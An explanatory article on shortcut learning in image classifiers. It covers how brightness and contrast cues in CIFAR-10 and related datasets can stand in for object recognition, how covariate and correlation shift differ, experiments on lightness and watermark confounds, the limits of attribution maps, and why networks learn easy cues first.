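# Brightness, Contrast and Other Image Corruptions as Shortcuts, and What CIFAR-10-C Measures

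## What is a shortcut, and how can brightness or contrast become one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute the answer from the pixels using a large number of adjustable constants called parameters. Training sets these parameters using pictures that people have labelled with the right class. The labels don't specify which property of a picture makes its class right. If the cats in the training pictures are mostly darker than everything else, a network can get most of them right by responding to darkness, but it is then likely to misclassify a cat in full sunlight.

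A rule of this kind is a shortcut. The standard framing comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which treats failures already known by names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect as one problem. Brightness and contrast are convenient for studying shortcuts because a researcher can change either with a line or two of code and leave the object in the picture as it was. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing, with the classes equally represented in both.

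### Why training picks up any cue that predicts the label

A cue is any measurable property of an image that a model can use to predict its label. Average brightness, the amount of green and the outline of an ear are all cues.

For each training image the network puts out a probability for every class. A loss function turns the probability of the correct class into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training then nudges the parameters, over many small steps, in whatever direction lowers the average penalty over all N training images:

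average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The objective depends only on the network's output and the label, not on which attribute of the image the prediction came from. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a network trained this way will therefore favour an irrelevant attribute if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the relevant one.

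With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the image does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 2.30. Now suppose that each class has its own brightness level. Of every 100 training images of a class, 95 have that level and the other five are spread evenly across the nine remaining levels. A model that uses only brightness can reduce the average loss to about 0.31 and classify 95% of the training images correctly, without using any information about the objects in them. A much weaker link also helps a little. If only 20 images in 100 have their class's level, brightness alone can reduce the loss from 2.30 to 2.26.

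This reasoning applies to a model that has no better cue. Once a network can identify the object in every training image with near certainty, brightness adds almost no information. So a correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible but does not prove that a trained model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines spurious correlation in a way that separates the correlation from the model's use of it. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with a class y if P(Y=y | A=a) differs from P(Y=y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the class. A trained model may rely on only some of these attributes, depending partly on how early in training it learns each one.

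### Stars, moons and tanks

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position. This showed that it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

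At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right answer on every picture from the same source, so telling them apart requires pictures on which the rules give different answers. Researchers ordinarily make a test set by setting aside a random part of the same collection. Such a test set is nearly useless for finding shortcuts because it contains the same accidental patterns as the training set.

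A shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data, and it fails when the link between cue and label changes. A rule is not a shortcut just because it is simple. Which shortcuts a network can learn also depends on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

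The best-known story about a brightness shortcut concerns tanks. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network passes its test on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Somebody then notices that the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and the empty forest pictures on a sunny one, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

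The story of a neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, is the most thorough investigation. Branwen collected versions in print from 1992 onwards and found no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and which pictures were sunny. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told a version without weather, in which a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently and the network was measuring the total light in the scene. Branwen traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked from the audience at a talk. Fredkin recalled in 2013 that the talk, about half a century earlier, was on a network that detected tanks, and that he had suggested it was only separating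 a bright picture from a dim one. Nothing indicates that anybody checked. The talk was most likely about an early 1960s project on aerial photographs, whose engineers seem to have applied a filter that removes absolute brightness before classification. In that case, Fredkin's guess would have been wrong.

The failure in the story could still happen, and similar failures have been documented. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

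### Brightness and contrast as operations on pixels

Every picture has some brightness and some contrast, and in that sense they are cues. A researcher can also change them. A corruption is a change to an image, such as brightening, blurring or JPEG compression, that leaves its correct label the same. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) included both brightness and contrast among the fifteen corruptions in their ImageNet-C benchmark, and made a smaller version for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10-C. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of their code, which shows the exact operations. Pixel values here run from 0 (none of a colour) to 1 (the maximum).

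To brighten an image, the code converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three colour numbers. It adds a constant to the value, cuts off anything above 1, and converts back. With a constant of 0.2, a brownish pixel (0.40, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.60, 0.30, 0.15). Its value rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the other two numbers grow in proportion because hue and saturation stay fixed. A mid-grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). The value of a pale red pixel (0.90, 0.45, 0.45) would reach 1.10, so the code cuts it off at 1 and the pixel becomes (1.00, 0.50, 0.50). The cut-off destroys some information, because greys at 0.85 and 0.95 both end up at 1.

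For contrast, the code computes the mean of each colour channel over the whole image and then shrinks every pixel's distance from that mean by a constant factor c:

new value = mean + c · (old value − mean)

The table shows both operations applied to an image of four grey pixels. The constants are those the code uses for 32-pixel images at the fourth of five strengths (add 0.2 for brightness, c = 0.3 for contrast). The last two columns show two ways of rescaling the result before it enters a network.

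| Version | Pixel values | Mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled with dataset-wide statistics | Rescaled with the image's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Brightened | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.4, 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Lower contrast | 0.41, 0.47, 0.53, 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.36, −0.12, 0.12, 0.36 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

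Brightening an image raises its mean pixel value without changing the spread, as long as no pixels are clipped at the maximum. Lowering the contrast narrows the spread around the same mean. Both changes keep the pixels in the same order from dark to light, so edges and outlines stay where they were.

Changing an image's brightness or contrast does not change its label, because the label names the object, and a frog in dim light is still a frog. Hendrycks and Dietterich build this into their measure of robustness, which is the probability, averaged over corruptions, that the classifier's answer for the corrupted image matches the label of the original. They note that brightness varies with daylight, and contrast with the lighting and the object's colour. But with a contrast factor of c = 0, every pixel would equal the mean, and the image would be a uniform patch still labelled "frog" that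 nobody could recognise as one.

Standardising pixel values can remove brightness and contrast cues, depending on which mean and standard deviation are used. Branwen says that practitioners commonly standardise pixel values, which tends to remove overall brightness, and gives this as a reason why a modern network would be less likely to repeat the tank story. If the program standardises each image with that image's own mean and standard deviation, all three versions in the table become identical, and neither cue survives. (The match is only approximate in colour images and where pixel values have been cut off.) But it is also common to use a single mean and standard deviation computed over the whole training set, which the table takes to be 0.5 and 0.25. Every image then undergoes the same subtraction and division, so images still differ in brightness and contrast, and both cues reach the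 network.

### Sensitivity and reliance

A network can misclassify dark pictures in two quite different ways. If it was trained on hardly any dark pictures, faint edges activate its filters only weakly, and it may label a dark picture of a dog as a cat, deer or horse, with no particular pattern. A network trained on many dark pictures, nearly all of them of cats, labels the same picture "cat", and does the same with dark pictures of trucks and ships.

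The network that has rarely seen dark images is sensitive to darkness. Sensitivity is how much a model's accuracy changes when a corruption is applied regardless of class. The cat-answering network shows reliance, which is how far a model uses a cue as evidence for a particular class. If a whole test set is darkened, both networks may lose the same amount of accuracy. They differ in which wrong classes they choose, and darkness helps the cat-answering network on pictures of cats.

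Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Their list of useful tests therefore includes ImageNet-C, alongside toy datasets whose training images researchers have given a pixel or image quality that predicts the class. For brightness and contrast, this broad usage doesn't distinguish a model that the corruption makes less accurate from one that uses the corruption to predict the class, though it is fine for many other purposes.

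### Covariate shift and correlation shift

The same distinction applies to the ways test data can differ from training data. In covariate shift, the images look different but the relation between image and correct label stays the same. Correlation shift changes how a cue is associated with the label.

CIFAR-10 can illustrate both. For a covariate shift, suppose that brightness is unrelated to class in the training images, and that we brighten every test image by the same amount, frogs and trucks alike. The test images now look different from the training images, but brightness still doesn't predict class.

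The ten brightness levels from earlier can also illustrate a correlation shift. In training, 95% of airplanes have the darkest level, 95% of automobiles the next, and so on up to trucks at the brightest. In the test set, every class appears equally often at every level. Each level holds a tenth of the images in both sets, so their brightness histograms are identical, but the relationship between brightness and class has changed. An image at the darkest level has a 95% probability of being an airplane in training and a 10% probability in the test set. A model that uses only brightness therefore drops from 95% accuracy to 10%, which is chance.

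In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) quantify this distinction for features that do not determine the label. Feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets produce what they call diversity shift, which is the part of covariate shift that consists of new appearances. For values that occur in both, they measure how much the class probabilities given that value differ between the datasets, and call the weighted total correlation shift. Both measures run from 0 to 1. In the ten-level example, brightness level has a correlation shift of 0.85 and a diversity shift of 0. If all training images had one brightness and all test images another, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

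Strictly by the definition, a correlation shift is also a covariate shift, in which combinations such as "bright airplane" go from rare to common. A bright airplane is an airplane in both datasets, so even in the ten-level example the relation between the *full image* and its label never changes. Ye and colleagues likewise assume that one labelling rule holds throughout. The two shifts can be told apart only relative to a cue, by checking whether the link between that cue and the label changes. Papers also use different terms for these shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses "spurious correlation" for a link that holds in training but not in testing, and "unseen data shift" for attribute values that appear only in testing.

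Researchers who study shortcuts in image classification commonly work with correlation shift. As *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) summarises the method, they build training data in which the label is strongly correlated with an irrelevant attribute, then evaluate on data that break the correlation. CIFAR-10-C instead tests covariate shift, since it applies each corruption to all ten classes alike. Ye and colleagues compared training methods designed to cope with changed data on two groups of datasets, one with mainly diversity shift and the other with mainly correlation shift. Most of the methods beat plain average-loss training on at most one group, so good results on one kind of shift are weak evidence of good results on the other.

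## What happens when lightness alone is tied to the class?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced this kind of correlation shift in real photographs, using lightness as the cue. They took 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, none containing both, from COCO (Common Objects in Context, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs). They then trained convolutional networks to tell the two classes apart, linking lightness to the class for some networks but not others.

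### Three training sets from the same photographs

The lightness of a pixel is the average of the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values. Clark and colleagues changed it by histogram matching, which ranks an image's pixels from darkest to lightest and gives each one the lightness at the same rank in a chosen target distribution. Like brightening, this leaves the outlines of objects in place.

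The target lightness distributions were three Beta distributions, which are defined on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(3,3) is a symmetric hump with a mean of 0.5, Beta(2,4) leans towards the dark end with a mean of 0.33, and Beta(4,2) leans towards the bright end with a mean of 0.67. The standard deviation is 0.19 for the symmetric curve and 0.18 for the other two, so the manipulation changes brightness a lot but contrast very little. Every image gets one of the three distributions, which also removes the photographs' natural differences in overall lightness.

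| Setting | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 50% dark, 50% normal | 50% bright, 50% normal |
| Balanced | 25% dark, 50% normal, 25% bright | 25% dark, 50% normal, 25% bright |
| Baseline | 100% normal | 100% normal |

In both the confounded and balanced sets, a quarter of the images are dark, half are normal and a quarter are bright. The sets differ only in how lightness is paired with the classes. The confounded set has no dark vehicles and no bright animals, so a network can classify every dark or bright training image correctly from lightness alone. Lightness doesn't help with the normal images, so the network has to learn something about the objects to do better than chance on them.

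The networks were small, with three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and they received hue, lightness and saturation as separate input channels. An ordinary network receives red, green and blue and would have to compute lightness from them, so this design may make the lightness cue unusually easy to pick up. For each setting, Clark and colleagues made five random splits into 21,000 training, 4,500 validation and 4,500 test images, and trained five networks per split. They kept the version of each network from the epoch with the best validation score. The validation images came from the same setting as the training images, so selecting networks this way did not discourage a lightness shortcut.

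### The scores

The study measures performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen vehicle image as more vehicle-like than a randomly chosen animal image, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "animal" and "vehicle".

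The table gives the average AUROC, multiplied by 100, for every combination of training and test setting.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The largest standard deviation across runs is 0.021, apparently on the 0-to-1 scale. That would be about two points in the table, far less than the fall from 96.8 to 64.3.

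The other two rows rule out the explanation that dark and bright images are just hard. Networks trained on baseline images, none of which were darkened or brightened, lost about two points on the balanced test set. This loss measures their sensitivity to the manipulation. Networks trained on balanced images, which included dark and bright examples of both classes, lost almost nothing on any test set. The confounded networks were trained on the same proportions of dark and bright images, but with no dark vehicles or bright animals, and they scored 25 points below the balanced networks on the balanced test set.

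### How much could lightness do by itself?

Consider a rule that ignores the object and scores an image as more vehicle-like the brighter it is. The three lightness distributions are far enough apart that the rule can, in principle, recognise each level perfectly. On the confounded test set, a random pair of one animal and one vehicle then falls into one of these cases:

- In half of the pairs the animal is dark. The vehicle is normal or bright, so the rule ranks the pair correctly.
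- In a quarter of the pairs the animal is normal and the vehicle bright, and the rule is right again.
- In the remaining quarter both are normal. The rule gives them the same score, which counts as half.

The AUROC is therefore 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. It is 0.5 on balanced images, where the rule is right as often as it is wrong, and also on baseline images, where every pair is a tie.

So a network that had learned nothing about what a vehicle looks like could score 87.5 on the confounded test set, the same as the baseline networks, which were trained on data without a link between lightness and class.

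The confounded networks used both lightness and the objects, since they reached 96.8 on confounded images and 87.0 on baseline images, where lightness is useless. Counting pairs in the same way gives an idea of how they combined the two. Suppose a network uses only lightness when the two images differ in it, compares the objects only when lightness is equal, and is right in 87.0% of those comparisons at every lightness level, as it was on the baseline images. On confounded images, it would get three quarters of the pairs right by lightness and 87.0% of the rest right by object, for a score of 96.8. On balanced images, lightness is equal in 6 of every 16 pairs, gives the right answer in 5 and gives the wrong answer in 5, so the score would be 5/16 + (6/16) · 0.870, or 63.9 on the table's scale.

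| | Confounded test | Balanced test | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness only (calculated) | 87.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Lightness first, then object (calculated) | 96.8 | 63.9 | 87.0 (assumed) |
| Networks trained on confounded images (measured) | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |

The measured scores are very close to those of a classifier that uses the object only when lightness doesn't settle the class. Clark and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the match doesn't prove that the networks worked this way. For instance, a very obvious object may sometimes have overridden lightness, while the networks compared objects less well among dark or bright images, offsetting the effect on the scores.

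The paper's companion experiment shows that this outcome is not inevitable. It used 4,800 images each of cats and dogs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on these images scored 92.3 on test images with the same link, 79.0 on a balanced set with the watermark on half of each class, and 86.3 on images without watermarks. If the networks had always given the watermark priority over the animal, the same arithmetic would give about 68 on the balanced set. Their actual score was well above that, so the animal must often have outweighed the watermark. A likely reason is that the watermark cue was wrong for one training image in five, while the darkening and brightening were never wrong. But the two experiments also differ in their photographs, image size and type of cue, so this explanation is a guess.

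### Taking the cue away or breaking its link to the class

The confounded networks scored 64.3 when both classes contained dark and bright test images. When all test images had normal lightness, the same networks scored 87.0, less than three points below the networks trained on such images. Someone who ran only the normal-lightness test could therefore conclude that lightness had done little harm.

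A simplified network makes the reason visible. Let it score how vehicle-like an image x is by

s(x) = w · c(x) + o(x)

where c(x) is −1 for a dark image, 0 for a normal one and +1 for a bright one, o(x) is the evidence from the object, and w is the weight the network puts on lightness. On the baseline test set c(x) is 0 for every image. The first term vanishes, and the ranking depends on o(x) alone. A network with w = 0 and one with w = 100 get the same AUROC, provided that they recognise objects equally well. A cue-removed test of this kind therefore measures what a network can do without the cue, and w is missing from the result altogether.

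On the balanced test set, the first term is present but unrelated to the class. A quarter of the images are now bright animals or dark vehicles, and a large w pushes them towards the wrong answer. The larger w is relative to the differences in o(x), the more pairs the network ranks wrongly. This cue-decoupled test exposes reliance on the cue by making the cue and the object disagree.

The cue-removed score can still fall indirectly. If a network already classifies the dark animals and bright vehicles by lightness, learning to recognize the objects in those images would barely reduce its training loss, so it may learn the objects less well. That could account for the three points the confounded networks lost on baseline images.

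Removing the cue can also shift a network's answers without affecting its AUROC. In the watermark experiment, the absence of a watermark was evidence for "cat", so taking the watermark off every test image pushes all the scores towards "cat". If the scores all shift equally, the ranking of the images and the AUROC stay the same, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off would fall because more dogs would be classified as cats. Normal lightness was equally common among animals and vehicles, so the lightness experiment largely avoids this problem.

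Even the balanced score understates the effect of misleading lightness, because it averages over all pairs, including those where lightness is neutral or helpful. A test on only bright animals and dark vehicles would be more severe. Class-correlated Corrupted CIFAR-10, a training set in which most images in each class have that class's own corruption, allows a comparable test with ten classes.

### White patches and local intensity in other architectures

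Clark and colleagues used only convolutional neural networks (CNNs). *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) used a cue-removed test to compare CNNs with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and vision transformers (ViTs). An MLP takes the pixels as one long list and connects every input to every unit of the next layer. A ViT cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others.

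They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to the training images, in a different place for each class. The square covers only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but its position always identifies the class. After training, they tested each network on images with and without the square, and called the absolute gap between the two accuracies the Accuracy Difference. They did this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothes, respectively), and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

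Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square and much lower without it. The gap was largest for ViTs and smallest for CNNs, with MLPs in between. A high learning rate, which changes the parameters more at each training step, widened the gap. Long training also widened it, as accuracy on images without the square kept falling.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added a shortcut closer to brightness, in which the pixel intensity of one region of the image varies with the class. Their two-page paper gives no separate results for it. For the positional shortcut, they found that ViTs did much better, close to CNNs, without positional encodings, the extra inputs that indicate where each patch was in the image. This makes sense, since the position of the white square is the whole cue. Yet in their abstract they single out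 ViTs without positional encodings as almost entirely ignoring the real image features when a shortcut is available. Both statements could be true if the one in the abstract refers to the intensity shortcut, which a transformer can detect without position information. The paper doesn't settle this, so it can't support a ranking of architectures by their reliance on brightness.

The ranking for the white square is also open to question, because the Accuracy Difference depends on how well a network can classify ordinary images as well as on how much it relies on the square. Suppose one architecture can reach at most 90% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another at most 55%. If both score 100% when the square gives away the class, their gaps are at least 10 and 45 points, even if each has learned as much about the objects as it can. Networks trained on unmodified images would show how much of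 the gap comes from this difference in ability, but neither paper reports any. Part of the drop may also occur because images without a square are unfamiliar, since every training image had one. By contrast, half of the confounded training images in the lightness experiment had normal lightness. A cue-decoupled version of the patch experiment would put the square in one of the ten positions at random, regardless of class, and count how often the network predicts the class that belongs to that position.

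### Can attribution maps show the difference?

Retesting a network requires images in which the cue no longer goes with the class. Many researchers instead inspect a trained network with a feature attribution method, which scores how important each input value of an image is to the network's answer. Plotted over the image, the scores form a heatmap. Much of the method's reputation comes from one case. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark, which their heatmaps highlighted, in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection. They showed that a classifier recognised horses by the watermark and failed without it.

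Clark and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether explanation methods highlight a cue *because* the network relies on it. Their networks were well suited to this test because the AUROC scores had already shown which ones used the cue. They applied five common methods (Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP) to the same test images with and without the watermark. They then divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the method assigns the area only average importance.

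The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever images the network had trained on. For watermarked cats and the LRP-ε variant, it averaged 1.97 in networks that had learned the shortcut, 1.76 in networks trained with watermarks that carried no information about the class, and 2.32 in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave 1.79. Across all networks, whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely present explained 2% to 3%. This second effect was in the expected direction for every method and statistically significant, but it is far too small to show whether a single network uses a shortcut.

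The results for lightness were similar. Lightness was a separate input channel, so its importance could be compared with the average over all three channels. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as evidence. If a network relies on lightness, a dark image should provide as much evidence as a bright one. The exception, Deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images than in normal ones, but only for the confounded networks, as a useful method should. It did not do this with the watermark. The gap between dark and bright images was also wider for the confounded networks, especially with the other LRP variant, LRP-αβ, so training had some effect on the maps.

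Part of the explanation seems to be how these methods treat large input numbers. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies the difference between each input value and a reference value by the output's average sensitivity to that input. If the reference is 0 and 0 stands for black, a black pixel gets an importance of zero in any network. Clark and colleagues checked the role of the encoding by repeating the watermark experiment with 0 for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were the same, and the AUROC scores were nearly the same. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, and Integrated Gradients did so for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

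Even an attribution method without this flaw could highlight a cue that the network doesn't use as a shortcut. A network trained on balanced images may detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the fur underneath. Statisticians call an input used this way a suppressor. A network could also measure the lightness of an image to correct for it before classifying the object. Such a network depends on the cue, but would not classify a dark vehicle as an animal because of its darkness. The experiments cover one type of convolutional network with the attribution methods at their default settings, so other combinations might do better, but a user would still need a test with known answers, like this one, to find out which.

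## Why does a network learn the corruption before the object?

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict either the object or the corruption in an image. The training set was class-correlated Corrupted CIFAR-10, with corruptions such as brightening, lower contrast and JPEG compression. Each class was paired with one corruption, which appeared in 99% of its images, called bias-aligned. The other 1%, called bias-conflicting, had a corruption paired with another class. In the unbiased test set, every class appeared equally often with every corruption. They repeated the experiment on Colored MNIST, in which each handwritten digit mostly has its own colour.

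| Property to predict | Property linked to it | Accuracy after training without the link | Accuracy after training with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Corruption | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A network that relied only on the corruption would get 10% of the objects right, which is chance. This network got 22.7%, so it had learned a little about the objects, but it could reach 80.0% without the link. When the task was to name the corruption, the link to the object lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. The link is equally strong in both directions, so its strength can't explain the difference between the two tasks.

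### Malignant and benign bias

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on the unbiased test set than training on data without the link, and benign if it doesn't. By this definition, corruption is a malignant bias for a network learning objects, but the object is an almost perfectly benign bias for a network learning corruptions. To explain the difference, they propose that a bias is malignant when the linked property is easier to learn than the one the network is supposed to predict.

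The definition mentions only the damage, so "easier" needs evidence of its own, or the explanation is circular. The accuracies without the link provide some, since corruptions are almost perfectly recognisable and objects are not. Better evidence comes from the order of learning. Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned images quickly dropped towards zero, while the loss on conflicting images *rose* at first and began to fall only when the aligned images had almost no loss left. Under a benign bias the two curves were nearly indistinguishable. (Their Learning from Failure training method exploits this difference in timing.)

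*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports the same order for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Colored MNIST. Up to the second epoch (pass through the training data), the network's output depended almost entirely on colour.

### A worked example with two features

A model with two inputs is enough to reproduce these curves. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The cue a has size 1 and agrees with the label in 95% of the images, so a = y in those and a = −y in the rest. The object feature o always agrees with the label but is fainter: o = 0.3y. Logistic regression gives each image the score

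s = w₁a + w₂o

and the loss ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. Both weights start at zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is then −½ times the label times the input, so gradient descent first moves each weight in proportion to the average of that product:

- for the cue, 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.9
- for the object, 0.3

The object feature is the better predictor, but its weight grows at a third of the rate of the cue's. The model then multiplies this smaller weight by a smaller input, so after one step the object contributes only a tenth as much to the score as the cue does. If the object feature also had size 1, its average would be 1.0 and it would contribute more than the cue from the start, which would make the bias much less harmful.

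The table follows the model through training, using the whole dataset and a learning rate of 1 at every step.

| Steps | Cue weight w₁ | Object weight w₂ | Loss, aligned images | Loss, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 2.41 | 1.46 | 0.06 | 2.10 |
| 260 | 1.84 | 6.13 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 19.7 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

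The loss on conflicting images triples before it starts to fall, because the cue pushes their scores the wrong way and the cue weight w₁ grows early in training. Once the aligned images have little loss left, the conflicting ones supply a large part of the remaining gradient, though they are only 5% of the data. They push w₁ down and the object weight w₂ up. After about 260 steps, 0.3w₂ overtakes w₁ and the model classifies the conflicting images correctly too.

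With unlimited training, this model would drop the cue for all practical purposes. When w₂ is large, the average loss is approximately

e^(−0.3w₂) · (0.95e^(−w₁) + 0.05e^(w₁))

The factor in brackets is smallest at w₁ = ½ ln 19, or about 1.47, while increasing w₂ always lowers the loss. The cue weight therefore settles near 1.47, and the object weight keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly. The cue's share of the score tends to zero, and the model classifies every image in an unbiased test set correctly.

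The networks in the swap experiment trained for 200 epochs, continuing long after they had learned the aligned images, and still scored 22.7%.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-feature model can fit a conflicting image only through the object feature, because it has no other input to use. A real image has thousands of pixel values, including accidental details unique to it, and a deep network has enough parameters to respond to those details. The network can therefore keep the rule "bright means frog" and memorize the few bright trucks as exceptions.

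Suppose that the training set has 1,000 images, 50 of them conflicting, and that each image also has its own random pattern of 3,072 pixel values that vary by about 0.18. Such a pattern has a length of about 10, and patterns from different images are almost at right angles to one another. In the long run, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the smallest weights that give every training image a margin (y times s) of at least 1. Size here means the sum of the squared weights. There are two simple ways to reach that margin:

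- *Use the object.* This takes an object weight of 1/0.3 = 3.33, for a size of 11.1.
- *Use the cue and memorise.* A cue weight of 1 is enough for all aligned images. Each conflicting image then has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 from its own pattern, which takes weights of length 0.2 along that pattern. The size is 1 + 50 · 0.04 = 3.

Relying on the cue and memorising the exceptions is a much smaller solution than using the object. The best solution would mix the two but still rely heavily on the cue. The memorising solution grows with the number of conflicting images, while the object solution stays the same size, so the object solution becomes the smaller one above roughly 250 conflicting images. The memorised patterns hardly match a new image, so the model classifies it by the cue.

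Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a similar setup, with a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up fivefold. Without image-specific noise, the model first learned the cue and then moved to the true feature, as in the table above. With the noise, it reached zero training loss by memorising the conflicting examples and failed on new ones. They also proved that, with enough noise dimensions and a strong enough cue, a trained linear model classifies all its training examples correctly, but the probability that it predicts the cue's class on new examples tends to 1.

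Bayat and colleagues found evidence of memorisation in real networks too. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. They estimated how much the network's prediction for a training image depended on that image having been in the training set, and found greater dependence for birds on the unusual background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of such minority examples to a small set of neurons, and attributes the network's high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on these examples to this memorisation.

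This could make larger networks worse on minority groups, the examples where the cue doesn't match the label. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing a model's size well beyond the point of zero training error can raise its test error on these groups even as the average error falls. They explain that training tends to favour solutions that memorise fewer examples, and a network that relies on the cue has to memorise only the minority.

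### Simplicity bias

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because networks prefer some cues even when there are no exceptions to memorise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which either of two features predicts the label perfectly. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 vehicle. One class pairs a 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck.

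To find out whether a trained network used the digit half or the vehicle half of each image, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which breaks its link to the label. They scored the networks with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance for two equal classes. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the digits but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised the vehicles. The networks had not used the vehicles, even though the vehicles also predicted the label perfectly.

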